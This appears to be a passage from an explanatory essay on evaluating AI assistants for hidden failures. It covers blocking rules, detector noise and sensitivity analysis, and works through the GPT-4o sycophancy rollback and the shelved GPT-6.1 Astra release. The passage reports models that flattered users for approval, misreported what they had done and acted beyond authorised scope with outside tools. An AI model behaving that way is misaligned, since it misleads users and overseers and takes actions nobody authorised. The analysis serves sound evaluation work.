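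The comparison needs a good reference factor. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that a weak one makes a result look more robust, and they reject any universal threshold for a safe robustness value. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes many ways to define the relative importance of two factors, each leading to a different robustness check. According to *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), the robustness value can also mislead when whole groups get the same treatment. This would matter if a company gave one assistant to each department. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) cautions that even a very favourable comparison cannot rule out an omitted factor.

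### A weighted term or a blocking condition

An evaluator who can measure the failure at least roughly can add that measurement to the score as a weighted term or use it as a separate condition that can block a release.

Suppose a new version of B has 20 visible failures and 20 hidden ones per 1,000 tasks. Its total harm is 220 and A's is 250, so a weighted sum ranks the new version ahead. A rule that blocks any assistant with more than 10 hidden failures per 1,000 tasks would exclude it. If a hidden failure really is 10 times as bad as a visible one, choosing A under this rule causes 30 more units of harm. If it is 20 times as bad, the new version does 420 units of harm and A does 300, so the rule prevents a bad choice. A blocking rule is therefore most useful when nobody can confidently estimate the harm of a hidden failure, or when no improvement elsewhere could make up for it.

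Noise can also make a blocking condition give the wrong result. With the detector from the running example, 10 hidden failures per 1,000 tasks correspond to 13.9 flags. If the evaluator tests 1,000 tasks and blocks any assistant with more flags than that, the rule will wrongly block A about 31% of the time and let B through about 29% of the time. With 10,000 tasks, these errors fall to about 4% and 6%. A stricter limit would block B more often, but also A.

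### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because of good test results, although some expert testers felt that something was off. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

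Before release, OpenAI ran safety tests, hands-on trials by its own experts, an A/B test with a small number of users, and offline tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

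The experts did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, because some of them were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test, in which users had responded well.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to training. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would probably do well on them.

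The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

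OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality if proxy measurements or qualitative signals pointed to them, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users who volunteered to give direct feedback.

### What it costs to block on an impression

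The testers were right about GPT-4o, but one case is not enough to tell how often such impressions are right. People remember warnings more readily when the release turned out badly than when it turned out well.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault that no test covers. Testers feel uneasy about 6 of those 10, and also about 18 of the 90 sound updates. If the company blocks all 24, it stops 6 faulty updates and 18 sound ones. This policy is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than three times as much harm as holding back a sound one, which may well be true for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

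A vague impression has other drawbacks. Developers can't fix a fault that nobody can describe, and a manager who dislikes a release for other reasons can always find someone who feels uneasy about it. A short delay is less disruptive than cancelling the release and gives the team time to gather evidence. For example, the testers could collect the answers that bothered them, and the developers could then ask the old and new models 200 similar questions and count how often each endorses a bad plan.

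### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it more often went beyond what the user had authorised. It would carry on without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

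Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The improvement could have offset the overreach in a weighted score, but OpenAI treated the safety results as a reason to block the release.

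The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a more capable product over its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the company would act on an impression alone, because this time the model had done poorly on tests for the failures. The news reports include neither the scores nor the required standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

### What an evaluation report should state

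Readers of an evaluation can do this kind of analysis themselves if the evaluator gives them four pieces of information. For the two assistants, these might be:

| What to state | Entry for A and B |
|---|---|
| Failures not covered | Hidden failures, and any damage that appears after the test ends |
| Detection rates | The available detector catches 40% of hidden failures and wrongly flags 1% of failure-free tasks |
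| Tipping point | B's lead of 50 units disappears if it makes more than 5 extra hidden failures per 1,000 tasks |
| Most useful extra measurement | Expert review of about 790 tasks per assistant |

Safety benchmarks often lack even a list of gaps. Only about a third of those in the review by Yu and colleagues included one. A report should give the source of its detection rates, such as a random audit or planted failures, and the number of failures used to calculate them. It should also state the harm per failure assumed for the tipping point, so that readers who disagree with that figure can recalculate the tipping point.

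Formal analyses of this kind are uncommon in research too. Cinelli and Hazlett looked at 64 political science papers from 2017 that estimated causal effects without a randomised experiment, and only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

The most useful extra measurement is the one that could change the decision or make it much safer. For example, in a trial of inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease, Martinez, Rabe and colleagues (2021, *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial of Budesonide/Glycopyrrolate/Formoterol*) had found fewer deaths on a three-drug combination than on one of the two-drug treatments, but they did not know whether 384 of the 8,509 patients were alive at the end of the year. They asked clinics to contact families and search public records, and traced 354 of these patients.

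The search barely changed the estimated reduction in the risk of death, from 46% to 49%, but it greatly raised the tipping point. Before the search, the result would have lost statistical significance if patients' risk of death on the three-drug combination had risen six- or sevenfold after they left the study. After the search, the risk would have had to rise more than 227-fold. Recruiting more patients while losing track of the same share would not have raised the tipping point like this.

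Testing the assistants for visible failures on ten times as many tasks would cut the standard error of B's lead from 17 units to about 5, but about 5 extra hidden failures would still erase the lead. If experts instead reviewed 790 tasks from each assistant for hidden failures, the combined result would favour A about 83% of the time.
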